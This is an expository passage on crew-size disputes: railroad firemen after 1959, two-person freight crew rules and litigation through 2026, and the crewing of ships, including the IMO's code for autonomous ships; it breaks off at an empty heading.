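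President Kennedy appointed a three-member emergency board in April. It included Nathan Feinsinger, who had led Kennedy's commission on the airlines' third cockpit seat. The board found the two sides closer than their public statements suggested. The railroads did not deny that most of the fireman's work was necessary, but said other crew members could do it. The union implied that the railroads could drop firemen from a significant number of daylight yard jobs and branch-line trains.

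The board therefore proposed a procedure for deciding which jobs to keep. A railroad could leave a fireman's job unfilled when it fell vacant, and the union would have five days to object. To restore the job, the union would have to show that leaving it unfilled endangered safety or overburdened the rest of the crew. The job would stay empty in the meantime.

The unions refused these terms, and in July they also rejected Kennedy's offer to have Justice Arthur Goldberg arbitrate. With a national strike close, Kennedy asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission impose temporary rules. Congress instead set up a special arbitration board, partly to avoid creating a precedent, and limited the board's award to two years. Under the law of August 28, the arbitrators had to consider adequate and safe service to the public and the interests of both sides. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970)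 later called this the first law to require arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

### The award of November 1963

The board had two members from the railroads, two from the unions and three neutrals, whom Kennedy named after the others could not agree. The neutrals wrote the award, the railroad members concurred and the union members dissented.

The arbitrators found no evidence for the charge that firemen were "paid to do nothing." They thought firemen did useful work, but that freight trains didn't need them because the brakeman who usually rode in the cab already served as a second lookout. In case the engineer collapsed, the award required a fireman on any yard locomotive without a working dead-man control. The neutral arbitrators accepted that some unusual runs might still need a fireman.

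Each railroad would list the freight and yard crews that it thought could work without a fireman. The local union chairman would then have 30 days to choose up to 10 percent of those crews to keep a fireman, on grounds of safety or workload, and nobody could challenge his choice. The railroad could remove firemen from the rest. The parties would repeat the process every three months for new and discontinued crews.

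The arbitrators' 10 percent limit was a compromise. It applied in every district, mountainous or flat, so it could not have matched the share of difficult runs in each. But the union could put the remaining firemen where it thought they mattered most.

What happened to a fireman depended on his length of service, as the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967) records:

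| Service | Treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | A job until retirement or resignation |
| 2 to 10 years | A guarantee of a comparable job |
| Less than 2 years | Dismissal with severance pay, in some cases six months' wages |

The railroads paid about $36 million in severance, or $2,000 for each of the 18,000 jobs they removed. They later said the cuts had saved more than $1 billion in six years.

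Engineers got a share as well. They had complained to the Canadian commission that working without a fireman would add to their strain. In July 1964 the American engineers' union signed a contract that paid an engineer an extra $1.50 a day whenever he worked a freight or yard locomotive without a fireman, according to the National Mediation Board. Over 250 days this came to $375, about 6 percent of the average fireman's 1958 earnings.

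The arbitrators declined to set a national number for the rest of the train crew. Railroads and unions would negotiate locally, and a three-person board would settle any remaining disputes using guidelines on safety and workload. This process would end when the award expired.

### How many firemen there were

Horowitz counted about 32,000 freight and yard firemen in 1958. The railroads removed 18,000 jobs, which would leave 14,000, but Emergency Board No. 177 reported about 20,000 firemen in 1970. The board's figure includes firemen on passenger trains, which would explain most or all of the difference.

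The railroads' cost figures support this. In 1970 they said that restoring 18,000 firemen would cost $233 million a year, or about $12,900 each. At that rate, the $179 million they were spending on firemen would have paid for about 13,800, close to the 14,000 left on freight and yard work. The match may be partly coincidence, because traffic had changed since 1958.

By these figures, the railroads removed about 56 percent of the 1958 jobs. The award would have let them remove 90 percent if they had listed every crew. The guarantees for longer-serving firemen account for much of the difference.

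### After the award expired

Firemen began to lose their jobs in May 1964, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the unions' challenge to the award. The award expired for firemen on March 30, 1966, and the parties had not negotiated a replacement. The union thought the National Diesel Agreement would come back into force. The railroads thought the new arrangements would continue, and refused to bargain before the award ran out.

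In 1967 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave each side part of what it wanted. Under the Railway Labor Act, work rules stay in force until the parties change them by the usual procedure, so a train that had lost its fireman could keep running without one. The judges thought that restoring the old rules overnight would cause havoc and end the lifetime guarantees. But the procedure for removing firemen had expired with the award. If a train still had a fireman on the day the award expired, the railroad had to replace him when he retired or died. Any new run came under the National Diesel Agreement and needed a fireman. The judges acknowledged that this might mean a return to earlier practice.

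Railroads and the union then argued about what counted as a new run. The railroads wanted to run any new train without a fireman as long as the district had no more trains in total than it had under the award. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe* (1971). Under the ruling, a train that hauled produce every harvest was not new merely because it was idle in March 1966. A railroad could make modest changes to a train's schedule or route without making it a new run, but it could not disguise an essentially new operation as a change to an old one. As a result, two similar trains might have different crews because one had started running a few years earlier.

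State laws produced the same sort of difference. The Shore Line, a railroad that ran between Michigan and Ohio, removed firemen under the award in Michigan but had to keep them in Ohio because that state had a full-crew law.

The firemen's union had asked in November 1965 for a new national rule that would have required about 6,000 fewer firemen than the old agreement. The railroads nevertheless based their $233 million estimate on restoring all 18,000 firemen. At the railroads' own cost per fireman, the union's proposal would have cost about $155 million.

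A settlement became easier in January 1969, when the firemen's union merged with three others, including the main brakemen's union, to form the United Transportation Union. The new union represented both firemen and brakemen, and in mediation in 1970 it tentatively agreed to combine the two jobs. The talks failed over portable radios, which some railroads paid workers extra to use. On July 7 the union struck three railroads, and President Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177 the same day.

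The board decided that neither arbitration nor imposed recommendations had worked, and that only a settlement the parties bargained themselves was likely to last. It recommended the combined job, with existing firemen's positions cut only through attrition and no new firemen hired. The union would stop opposing the repeal of full-crew laws, and neither side could reopen the question for five years.

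The final agreement, dated July 19, 1972, let the railroads phase out freight and yard firemen as the existing ones left, but kept the position as a route to becoming an engineer. According to a United Transportation Union summary, each railroad must run a program to train firemen and promote them to engineer, including those hired after that date. The agreement came more than 12 years after the notices of 1959. Canadian Pacific had needed about two years, partly because it offered to keep most of its firemen before anyone ordered it to.

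### Featherbedding and safety

The arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen did nothing, which the railroads had not defended before the 1963 emergency board. But every neutral panel that considered the question agreed with the milder charge that the rules kept more people than the work needed on most freight and yard diesels.

The union presented its most direct safety evidence in 1970. By then thousands of crews had worked without firemen for several years, and the union's experts used statistics to argue that accident rates had risen as a result. Doctors testified about the stress on engineers who worked without firemen. The railroads replied that the changes in accident rates had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board found the union's evidence "not sufficiently compelling," but it published no accident rates, so readers could not check its finding.

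The evidence would have been hard to interpret in any case, because accident rates can also rise when track gets worse or trains change. Comparing crews with and without firemen would not have solved this, because the union had placed some of the remaining firemen on the runs it considered most dangerous. Those runs might have had more accidents even if the firemen were preventing some.

The panels had better evidence that a third person in the cab added little than that a second did. Passenger trains and European railways had long run without a third person, and the American railroads wanted to keep two people in the cab of a passenger diesel. For freight trains, the arbitrators' reasoning depended on the brakeman riding with the engineer. It could not justify removing the brakeman as well as the fireman, as railroads did when later agreements cut freight crews from five people to two, unless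 the conductor rode in the cab instead.

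## Two-person crews on American freight trains

The 1963 arbitrators left it to the railroads and their unions to settle how many brakemen a train needed. Freight trains then carried about five people, usually an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and two brakemen. By the 1990s the usual crew was an engineer and a conductor, according to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal regulation set a minimum crew size. Railroads and local union committees had negotiated the cuts one railroad at a time.

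In exchange for smaller crews, the railroads typically agreed to pay workers on a short crew an extra allowance for each trip and a share of the savings, and to keep existing brakemen until they retired or took a buyout. The unions also won clauses, called moratoriums, that barred new proposals on certain subjects. Many of these lasted until the last worker protected by the agreement had left the railroad, so they still mattered decades later.

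### The arbitration over a crew of one

In 2019 several of the largest railroads sued for the right to propose one-person crews. The conductors' union, SMART-TD, successor to the United Transportation Union, argued that the moratoriums ruled the subject out. Because the dispute was about what existing contracts meant, it went to binding arbitration. On July 28, 2021, the arbitrators decided 2 to 1 for the railroads, with the union's member dissenting (Wilner, 2021, *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size*).

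The panel exempted the agreements whose moratoriums specifically mentioned crew size. The remaining agreements covered every conductor at BNSF and Norfolk Southern and about half of those at Union Pacific, or more than 60 percent of the conductors at the largest railroads. At Union Pacific, the exempt conductors included those on the former Chicago & North Western and Southern Pacific lines. The company could propose one-person crews on some of its lines but not on others because railroads it later bought had accepted moratoriums that mentioned crew size years before.

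The award gave the railroads only a right to bargain. Each one had to negotiate separately, through the usual steps of the Railway Labor Act.

Some railroads had already offered to pay conductors full wages and benefits until retirement age without requiring them to report for work, so they could take another job and collect both incomes. The offer was very attractive to conductors close to retirement, but SMART-TD's national leaders urged members to vote down any such deal. Under these deals, the railroads would not have replaced the conductors on those trains when they retired.

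The engineers had a different interest, since they would remain on the train. At BNSF their union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), had a contract clause that would raise engineers' pay if the railroad began using one-person crews. Railroaders call this "lonesome pay." In 2001 BLET had agreed to engineer-only trains on the Indiana Rail Road. Wilner, who had worked for both the railroads' trade association and the conductors' union, thought that BLET's support for two-person crews might weaken if other railroads offered lonesome pay.

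Five years after the award, the largest railroads still ran all their main-line trains with at least two people.

### What the second person does

The engineer does nearly all the driving. The conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical trouble. If a train stops because of a fault, the conductor usually climbs down and walks back to find it. Some freight trains are now almost three miles long, so the walk to the last car can take an hour.

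Railroads have spent more than $15 billion on Positive Train Control, which stops a train automatically when the engineer fails to. It guards against collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a section of track where people are working, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. In each case, a conductor watching from the cab might have caught the engineer's mistake, so the system takes over much of the conductor's work of checking the engineer.

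The system does little of the conductor's work on the ground. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. Somebody still has to set hand brakes on individual cars, uncouple a stopped train to open a blocked road crossing, and tell firefighters what the cars contain. The system also has outages and sometimes fails to start.

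Railroads expect to move many conductors from the cab to jobs on the ground. Whether this is as safe as keeping them in the cab depends largely on how quickly they could reach a stopped train, which will vary a great deal between busy main lines and remote ones.

### From Lac-Mégantic to a federal rule

In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and forcing 2,000 from their homes. The engineer, who was the only crew member, had parked the train uphill from the town for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled away with nobody aboard. A second person might have set more brakes or questioned the engineer's judgment, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident.

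A month later the FRA asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others to study crew size. While the committee was working, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation by its April 2014 deadline.

In March 2016 the FRA proposed requiring at least two crew members on most trains, though it admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In May 2019 it withdrew the proposal, mainly for that reason. It now blamed the Quebec accident on the engineer's failure to follow the rules, and thought that a lone engineer with a good emergency plan could have done what the crew did at Casselton. It also declared that no state could require a minimum crew size.

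SMART-TD challenged the withdrawal, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck it down. The judges concluded that it amounted to a national rule allowing one-person crews, issued without giving the public a chance to comment. They also held that the lack of data, which the FRA had cited as a reason not to require two people, did not justify stopping states from requiring two.

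The FRA proposed a new rule in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. That share reflects how well the unions can mobilize their members, so it is weak evidence about safety. The agency issued the final rule in April 2024, and it took effect that June.

Wilner noted that a former official of the conductors' union ran the agency during an earlier attempt to adopt a two-person crew rule, and a former railroad manager ran it when it tried to override state laws. Between 2016 and 2024 the agency changed its position twice, each time after the presidency passed to the other party, while the main evidence stayed nearly the same.

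### The routes to a crew of one

The 2024 rule requires two people on board by default. A railroad that wants to use only one must notify the FRA or get its approval, depending on the railroad's size, its cargo and its past practice.

| Railroad | Cargo | Requirement for a one-person crew |
|---|---|---|
| Regional or short line, already using one person for at least two years by June 2024 | As before, including hazardous materials | Notice |
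| Regional or short line, starting after that | No hazardous materials | Notice |
| Regional or short line, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Hazardous materials | FRA approval |
| One of the largest railroads | Any | FRA approval |

A railroad that gives notice must also adopt operating rules on accidents and radio contact, and fit the locomotive with an alerter. This device sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a set time, and then applies the brakes. The FRA previously required alerters only on locomotives that run faster than 25 miles per hour. The rule exempts some trains, including certain tourist trains and trains operated by remote control.

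To get approval for a one-person crew, a railroad must submit 15 kinds of information about its route, speeds and trains, and a risk assessment. The assessment lists the hazards of running with one person, estimates the risk of each, describes measures to reduce them and then estimates the risks again. The public has 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It approves the plan if one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. An approved railroad must report safety data every year.

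The 2022 draft would have required only that the plan be "consistent with railroad safety," which might have allowed a small increase in risk. The final wording allows none. It requires an equivalent level of safety and puts the burden of proof on the company, as European regulators do for leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise. The Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade group, called the test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice." That would be true if the FRA required accident statistics, but it requires a risk assessment. Because such an assessment consists largely of estimates, officials could probably find grounds to approve or refuse a plan, whichever they wanted.

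The two-year requirement is a weak test of safety. A short line that runs ten trains a week makes about 1,040 trips in two years. Even if none has an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as one in about 350 trips, at the 95 percent confidence level. The FRA wanted a record "of a reasonable length." Two years was enough to show how a railroad operates but far too short to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

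### What anyone knew about one-person crews

The FRA relied on six research reports, five of which it had sponsored. Their findings were about how crews work:

- The engineer and conductor think as a team, each keeping track of things for the other.
- A passenger conductor needs a wide range of knowledge and skills.
- Railroad workers suffer from fatigue.
- New train-control systems can add to the conductor's mental work.
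- New technology makes operations less predictable while crews adapt to it.
- Teamwork matters to safety.

This research explains how removing the conductor could cause accidents, but none of the reports showed that one-person trains had more accidents. A study of two people working together also can't show how well one person would manage with an alerter and automatic braking.

Accident reports were not much help in judging crew size. The FRA's form records how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the cab. On passenger trains these numbers can differ, because the engineer may drive alone while the conductors are in the cars. After an Amtrak train with a lone engineer in the cab derailed in Pennsylvania in 2015, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged the FRA to add the number of people in the cab to the form and use the data to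 evaluate its crew-size rules. Even with that change, the reports would not include accidents that a second person prevented.

In 2019 the FRA knew of no accident involving a one-person crew that a second crew member could have prevented. It also thought that one-person crews might have helped improve the industry's safety record. But most American freight trains with one-person crews ran on small railroads, so regulators can't learn much from them about three-mile trains on a crowded main line.

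Evidence from abroad has the same weakness. Engineers in the Netherlands were already driving alone when the Canadian commission visited in the 1950s. A lone driver is now normal on European freight trains, but those trains are seldom much longer than half a mile. Railroads also cite Amtrak's Acela, which has one engineer in the cab, though it carries conductors in its passenger cars.

### The 2026 decision

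Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by 2 to 1. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Embry Kidd joined, and Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented.

The law requires the secretary of transportation to issue rail safety regulations "as necessary." The railroads read this to mean that the FRA could issue only rules essential to safety and could not act on thin evidence. The majority held that the phrase lets the agency decide when to regulate, as long as the rule is reasonably related to safety.

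The railroads first argued in their reply brief that the rule was an unreasonable use of that power. The majority held that this was too late but answered the argument anyway, accepting four of the agency's reasons.

One argument was that the FRA had reason to be cautious. Trains were getting longer, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. Only a second crew member could do certain jobs well, such as securing a train with hand brakes. The accident figures may show that railroads were becoming less safe, but they don't show that a second person would have helped, because nearly all the trains on the largest railroads had two-person crews throughout those years.

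The judges also accepted the agency's reading of the six research reports and its view that Positive Train Control was still too new and unreliable to count on. The system's breakdowns are a good reason not to treat it as a full replacement for a conductor, though that reason will weaken as railroads gain experience with it.

The last reason was testimony from railroad workers and others. A former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn or the bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave the child away, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life. Other commenters described an ambulance that would have waited far longer at a blocked crossing without a second crew member, and warned that a lone engineer might fail to tell firefighters what a train was carrying. These accounts show that a second person sometimes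 saves a life, but they do not establish how often this happens.

The railroads' main complaint was that the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews were less safe. The majority replied that the law does not require a regulator to have statistics. Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, so waiting for proof would mean waiting for one-person trains to crash. The majority quoted an earlier ruling by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The judges added that the railroads had no evidence that crew size does not affect safety.

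This is a sound reason for a regulator to act before a disaster, but it doesn't explain why the crew should be two people. Brakemen could have told similar stories in the 1980s, and the FRA could have used them to require a crew of three. In practice, a precautionary rule protects whatever crew size bargaining has already produced.

### The cost of the conductors

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. The agency left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have removed, reasoning that a railroad could avoid this cost by winning approval for one-person crews. The majority accepted this, finding that the law did not require the agency to weigh costs and that the railroads had offered no sound estimate of the wages. The railroads also claimed that the FRA's figure was lower than its highest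 2016 estimate, $27.7 million, largely because the agency had ignored labor. The majority rejected this claim too. Only $2.01 million of the 2016 figure was for extra crew members.

Spread evenly over ten years at the 7 percent discount rate the FRA used, that sum comes to only about $286,000 a year, less than the cost of three conductors at $100,000 each. In 2016, too, the agency must have assumed that almost no railroad would cut its crews within ten years. If the rule preserves even 1,000 jobs that railroads would otherwise cut, it costs them $100 million a year.

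Leaving out the wages also makes the rule's benefits hard to explain. The rule can prevent an accident only by keeping a second, paid person on a train that would otherwise have run with one. If railroads would have kept two people anyway, the rule adds almost no wages and prevents almost no accidents. The FRA treated the wages as avoidable and described the benefits without giving them a dollar value, because it lacked the data to do so.

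### The dissent

Judge Branch would have struck down the rule on two grounds. The first was that the FRA had reversed itself without a good explanation. An agency may change its policy, but if the new policy contradicts facts it found earlier, it must explain why. In 2019 the FRA had found that the six reports did not show one-person crews to be less safe. In 2024 it said it had given the reports too little weight, but Branch found no reason why the same research now supported the opposite conclusion.

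She also checked each change since 2019 that the FRA had cited. Its evidence that trains were getting longer came from a study that used data ending in 2017 and was published in May 2019, the month the agency withdrew its first proposal. Its evidence of uncertainty about new technology came from a 2009 report that was one of the original six. The rise in human-error accidents did continue after 2019, but the agency never connected it to crew size. In her view, the FRA had relied on "the allegedly commonsense notion that two are better than one."

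The majority answered that the 2019 order no longer counted as the agency's policy because the Ninth Circuit had struck it down. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* called this an interesting question about changes of position. Branch's answer is more convincing, since the FRA itself had acknowledged changing its position and the Ninth Circuit had objected mainly to the ban on state laws. The majority added that even if the policy had changed, an agency may reasonably look at the same research again after a court rejects its reasoning.

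Branch's second ground was that the FRA had left wages out of its cost-benefit analysis. No law required the agency to compare costs and benefits, but she argued that once it chose to, it could not leave out an entire category of obvious costs. She also quoted the agency's lawyer, who had told the court that the FRA expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. That weakens the claim that railroads could easily avoid the cost.

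The National Taxpayers Union had filed a brief against the rule. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, it said it expected the railroads to ask all twelve Eleventh Circuit judges to consider the case, and then to go to the Supreme Court.

### The push for a law

The unions want Congress to write the two-person crew into law, because a later administration can repeal a regulation. SMART-TD's *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum* made this argument for bills in both chambers. The U.S. Senate's *Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) had eight sponsors, four from each party.

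Chris Deluzio sponsored the Railway Safety Act in the House. His Pennsylvania district felt the effects of the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, according to his office's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*. On May 21, 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the act, including its two-person requirement, to a large transportation bill. President Trump had endorsed the act that week as he sought union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). In his first term, his administration had withdrawn the two-person proposal and tried to block state crew laws.

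After the committee's decision, the bill still needed votes in the full House and Senate (SMART-TD, 2026). FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports claims by railroads and other businesses that the act would cost them billions of dollars and raise consumer prices. Congress had not passed it by August, when BLET welcomed the Eleventh Circuit's ruling and called for a law.

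BLET wanted the law to specify a certified engineer and a certified conductor. Its president, Mark Wallace, distinguished between "protecting a number and protecting the qualified professionals who perform the work." A rule that sets only the number lets the employer choose who fills each place, which is also why airline pilots and flight engineers had fought over the third cockpit seat.

### Jobs for life

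In 2025 Union Pacific proposed to buy Norfolk Southern and create the first coast-to-coast railroad. That September, it announced an agreement with the union SMART-TD (Union Pacific, 2025). The union's train crews and yardmasters would have job protection for the rest of their careers after the merger and would not be involuntarily furloughed because of it. In return, the union would support the merger before the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that rules on railroad mergers.

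The guarantee covers about 15,000 members. SMART-TD told them they would have financial security even if the railroads got "one-person crews or fully autonomous trains." It also said the agreement protects crafts, so conductors stay conductors. Whether the guarantee reaches that far depends on how an arbitrator would read it, because the company promised no furloughs as a result of the merger, and a railroad could argue that a conductor had lost his place to a later crew agreement instead.

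This is a form of attrition protection, since the announced terms do not oblige the railroad to fill a job after its holder retires. The union did not agree to smaller crews in exchange, and it kept fighting for the two-person rule in court. The deal may still make both sides fight less hard. Members with guaranteed jobs have less to lose from one-person crews, and for now the company saves little by taking a conductor off a train if it must keep paying him.

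BLET and the union of track workers announced in December 2025 that they opposed the merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern. Together they represented more than half of the two railroads' workers (Funk, 2025, *Over half the workers in the $85 billion Union Pacific/Northern Southern railroads*). Their leaders said that Union Pacific's promises to keep everyone employed weren't detailed enough to rely on. They also feared higher shipping rates, service disruptions and a loss of the safety improvements Norfolk Southern had made since East Palestine. SMART-TD said that most of the deal's critics opposed it because they had failed to get the same terms for themselves.

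Wallace also predicted that the merged company would hand lines serving small towns and factories to short-line railroads. He was talking about customers, but under the 2024 rule such transfers could also affect crew size. A short line can start running one-person trains that carry no hazardous materials by notifying the FRA, while Union Pacific would need approval to do so on the same track.

In September 2026 the mechanical workers' division of SMART signed a similar agreement. Union Pacific (2026) then said that a majority of the unions at the two railroads supported the merger. The opposing unions could still have more members. The same month, the Surface Transportation Board refused to dismiss the merger application.

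Another 57 parties, including the American Farm Bureau Federation and the trucking company J.B. Hunt, came out against the merger in November, according to a coalition of opponents whose announcement appeared in Railroad Workers United's *Rail & Labor News from RWU* (2026). The job guarantee will not take effect unless the Board approves the merger. If it does, the two railroads expect to complete the merger in the second half of 2027.

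## Ships' crews and dock cranes

A shipowner can register a ship in a country that allows smaller crews, because the country of registration decides how many people the ship must carry. A railroad doesn't have this option because it can't move its track to another country.

### How the flag sets the crew

A ship's flag state is the country that registers it. Under the main international treaty on ship safety, the flag state must give each larger ship a minimum safe manning document, which lists how many people the ship needs and what qualifications they must have. The owner proposes a crew, and the flag state approves it or asks for more people. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted principles for these decisions. They list factors to consider but contain no formula, so two governments can approve different crews for the same ship.

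Watchkeeping rules limit how small a crew can get. An officer must be on watch day and night at sea, and an international convention requires at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any week. Three officers who share the watch each stand 56 hours a week and may do up to 35 hours of other work. Two officers can still comply, but each must stand 84 hours a week, which leaves only seven for drills, paperwork and other work.

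The U.S. Coast Guard specifies a minimum crew size in each ship's certificate of inspection. For years this number had little effect because union contracts required up to twice as many people, according to the National Research Council's 1990 study *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*. As diesel engines and automation spread in the late 1960s, companies and unions began agreeing to crews of the minimum size.

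American President Lines, a container company, bought European-built ships designed for 11 people and sailed them with 21, because of American law, Coast Guard policy and its union contracts. At an illustrative $100,000 a year per position, the ten extra people would cost $1 million a year per ship. An owner can avoid this cost by registering the ship in a country such as Panama or Liberia, which accept foreign owners and let them hire sailors from almost anywhere. The Coast Guard inspects foreign ships in American ports, but it generally has to accept the crew that the country of registration approved, even if that crew would be illegal on an American ship.

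Only American ships may carry cargo between American ports, and the government reserves some of its own cargo for them. A ship that leaves the American flag loses this protected work, so a union in these trades can bargain for a larger crew without much risk that the ship will change flags. On other routes, each position the union wins gives the owner another reason to change flags.

### Fewer people in the engine room

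An American steamship of the 1960s carried about 45 people, 17 of them in the engine department. Three of the 17 were firemen, who tended the boilers, one on each watch. In 1964 owners began to install automatic boiler controls, and the Coast Guard stopped requiring the three positions on ships that had them. It could drop the requirement one ship at a time as owners bought the equipment, although a union contract might still keep the job. American railroads also started removing firemen that year, but only after more than four years of dispute and a special act of Congress.

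In the early 1970s, central controls replaced the oilers on watch and left one engineer on duty. Ships with slow-speed diesel engines then used computers to monitor the machinery, and the engine room could run unattended for long periods. Some changes on deck were much simpler. Each navigation watch had included an extra sailor to relieve the helmsman, and many ships dropped that position once they had a toilet and drinking water on the same deck as the pilothouse.

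American law made further cuts difficult because it required separate deck and engine departments and three watches, even though most engine workers no longer stood watches. In the late 1980s the Coast Guard worked around part of the law by allowing "maintenance departments," usually of five people who could work both on deck and in the engine room. This let ships sail with crews of about 20.

The National Research Council compared crews from several generations of ships:

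| Ship | Flag | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Steamship, 1960s | United States | 45 |
| Ship with a maintenance department, late 1980s | United States | 21 |
| German "Ship of the Future," 1980s | West Germany | 14 |
| German "Ship of the Future," 1980s | United States | 21 |
| Japanese "Pioneer" ship, late 1980s | Japan | 11 |

The equipment on the German ship was the same under either flag, so the seven extra people came from American law and labor contracts.

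European owners made their first large postwar cuts because they could not find enough sailors, which probably gave unions there less reason to resist. Before changing the rules, governments also let companies test smaller crews. In West Germany, Hapag-Lloyd ran four ships for 18 months with crews of 18, seven of whom could work in either department. In 1984 the government began allowing crews of 19 on even the largest ships. Japan cut its crews in steps. It wrote a crew of 18 into law in 1983, and 145 ships were sailing with 18 people by April 1985. Trials with 16 people began in 1982, with 14 in 1986 and with 11 in 1987, each on more automated ships.

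These trials could show whether a smaller crew got its work done and how tired it became, but much less about rare accidents. Hapag-Lloyd's four ships had a combined six years of service. Even if none had a serious accident in that time, the true rate could have been as high as one per ship every two years, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### The 1990 study

The Coast Guard commissioned the National Research Council's study because crews were shrinking around the world, according to MarineLink's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety*. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Federal investigators blamed several failures, including the third mate's fatigue and heavy workload. The Coast Guard had cut the ship's crew by 15 percent because the ship was automated, according to Professional Mariner's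 *Greater workload means ships need to have more crew*. The magazine suggested that the three crew members who had been cut might have prevented the spill, but admitted that nobody will ever know.

The study's committee found that accidents and injuries had fallen steadily for two decades while crews shrank by about half. The decline did not show that small crews were safe, because ships had also gained better equipment and come under new safety rules in those years. The committee could not establish a causal link between crew size and safety in either direction. It called for standard accident reports, better records of how much ships sailed, and data on the size of every crew, none of which existed worldwide.

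Maritime union speakers told the committee they worried about fatigue and about poor lookout when only two people stood a watch. They also doubted that smaller crews saved as much as owners expected. The committee agreed that fatigue needed research and noted that American shipping law had no meaningful standard for working hours. Without such a standard, sailors left in a reduced crew could end up doing the missing people's work in their rest time, and the accident records of the day would not have shown it.

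The committee was harsher about how the United States set crew sizes. The Coast Guard had no adequate method for judging how many people a highly automated ship needed, and its certificates were inconsistent. The crew laws had no clear safety purpose, and the committee concluded they "inhibit innovation without affording real gain in safety."

The committee proposed that an owner seeking a smaller crew list every task on the ship and show who would do it. After conditional approval, the crew would log its work during sea trials, and the Coast Guard would compare the logs with the plan. This resembles the workload assessment for a new airliner, but the evidence would come from working sailors instead of test pilots.

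### A code for ships with nobody aboard

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the first worldwide rules for ships that can operate without people aboard. Governments have been able to apply them voluntarily to cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more since July 1, 2026 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 1, 2030, and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. Several governments thought these dates unrealistic and suggested bringing the mandatory version into force in 2036 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026).

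IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies when a machine or a person ashore takes over a job the crew would otherwise do, such as steering, even if other sailors stay aboard. More automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. People ashore work from a remote operations center, which needs its own certificate.

An autonomous ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This standard is close to the equivalent level of safety that European regulators apply to airliners with one pilot at the controls. The comparison is uncertain at sea because the 1990 committee could not work out how much a conventional ship's safety depended on the size of its crew.

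One of the code's stated aims is to require human oversight and control. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from an office on land. The master must also be able to intervene, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, which inspects and certifies ships.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), legal scholar Shani Friedman pointed out an apparent contradiction in a late draft of the code. The draft defines an autonomous system as one that decides what to do without human intervention, yet it also requires human oversight and a minimum crew. She questioned whether any function could be completely autonomous under such rules.

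The requirement for oversight is the easier one to reconcile with autonomy. Autonomy is defined for particular systems under specified conditions, while the master is responsible for the whole ship. Software could steer for a week without correction while a master ashore watched and remained able to take over.

The minimum crew requirement is harder to reconcile with remote operation, because earlier IMO rules assumed that the crew would be on board. International rules also require the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it. The code lets a flag state treat a remote operations center as such a place, and as part of the ship's machinery space, so an officer there could count as being on watch. One government objected that nobody had enough experience with these centers to decide this yet. If flag states use the provision, a ship could meet its minimum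 crew requirement with people on land and nobody aboard.

The savings then depend on the supervision ratio, the number of ships assigned to each person. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If an operator can supervise only one ship, each ship needs at least 4.2 people ashore for that post alone, more than the three officers who traditionally share the watch at sea. If an operator can supervise six ships, the figure falls to 0.7 per ship.

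The IMO had earlier accepted in principle that one master might be responsible for several ships at once, but it has not set the conditions. It plans to gather evidence in an "experience-building phase," which a committee was due to design in December 2026. DNV notes that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete. Governments could therefore settle how many ships one master may be responsible for before they have much evidence.

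### What the seafarers' unions changed

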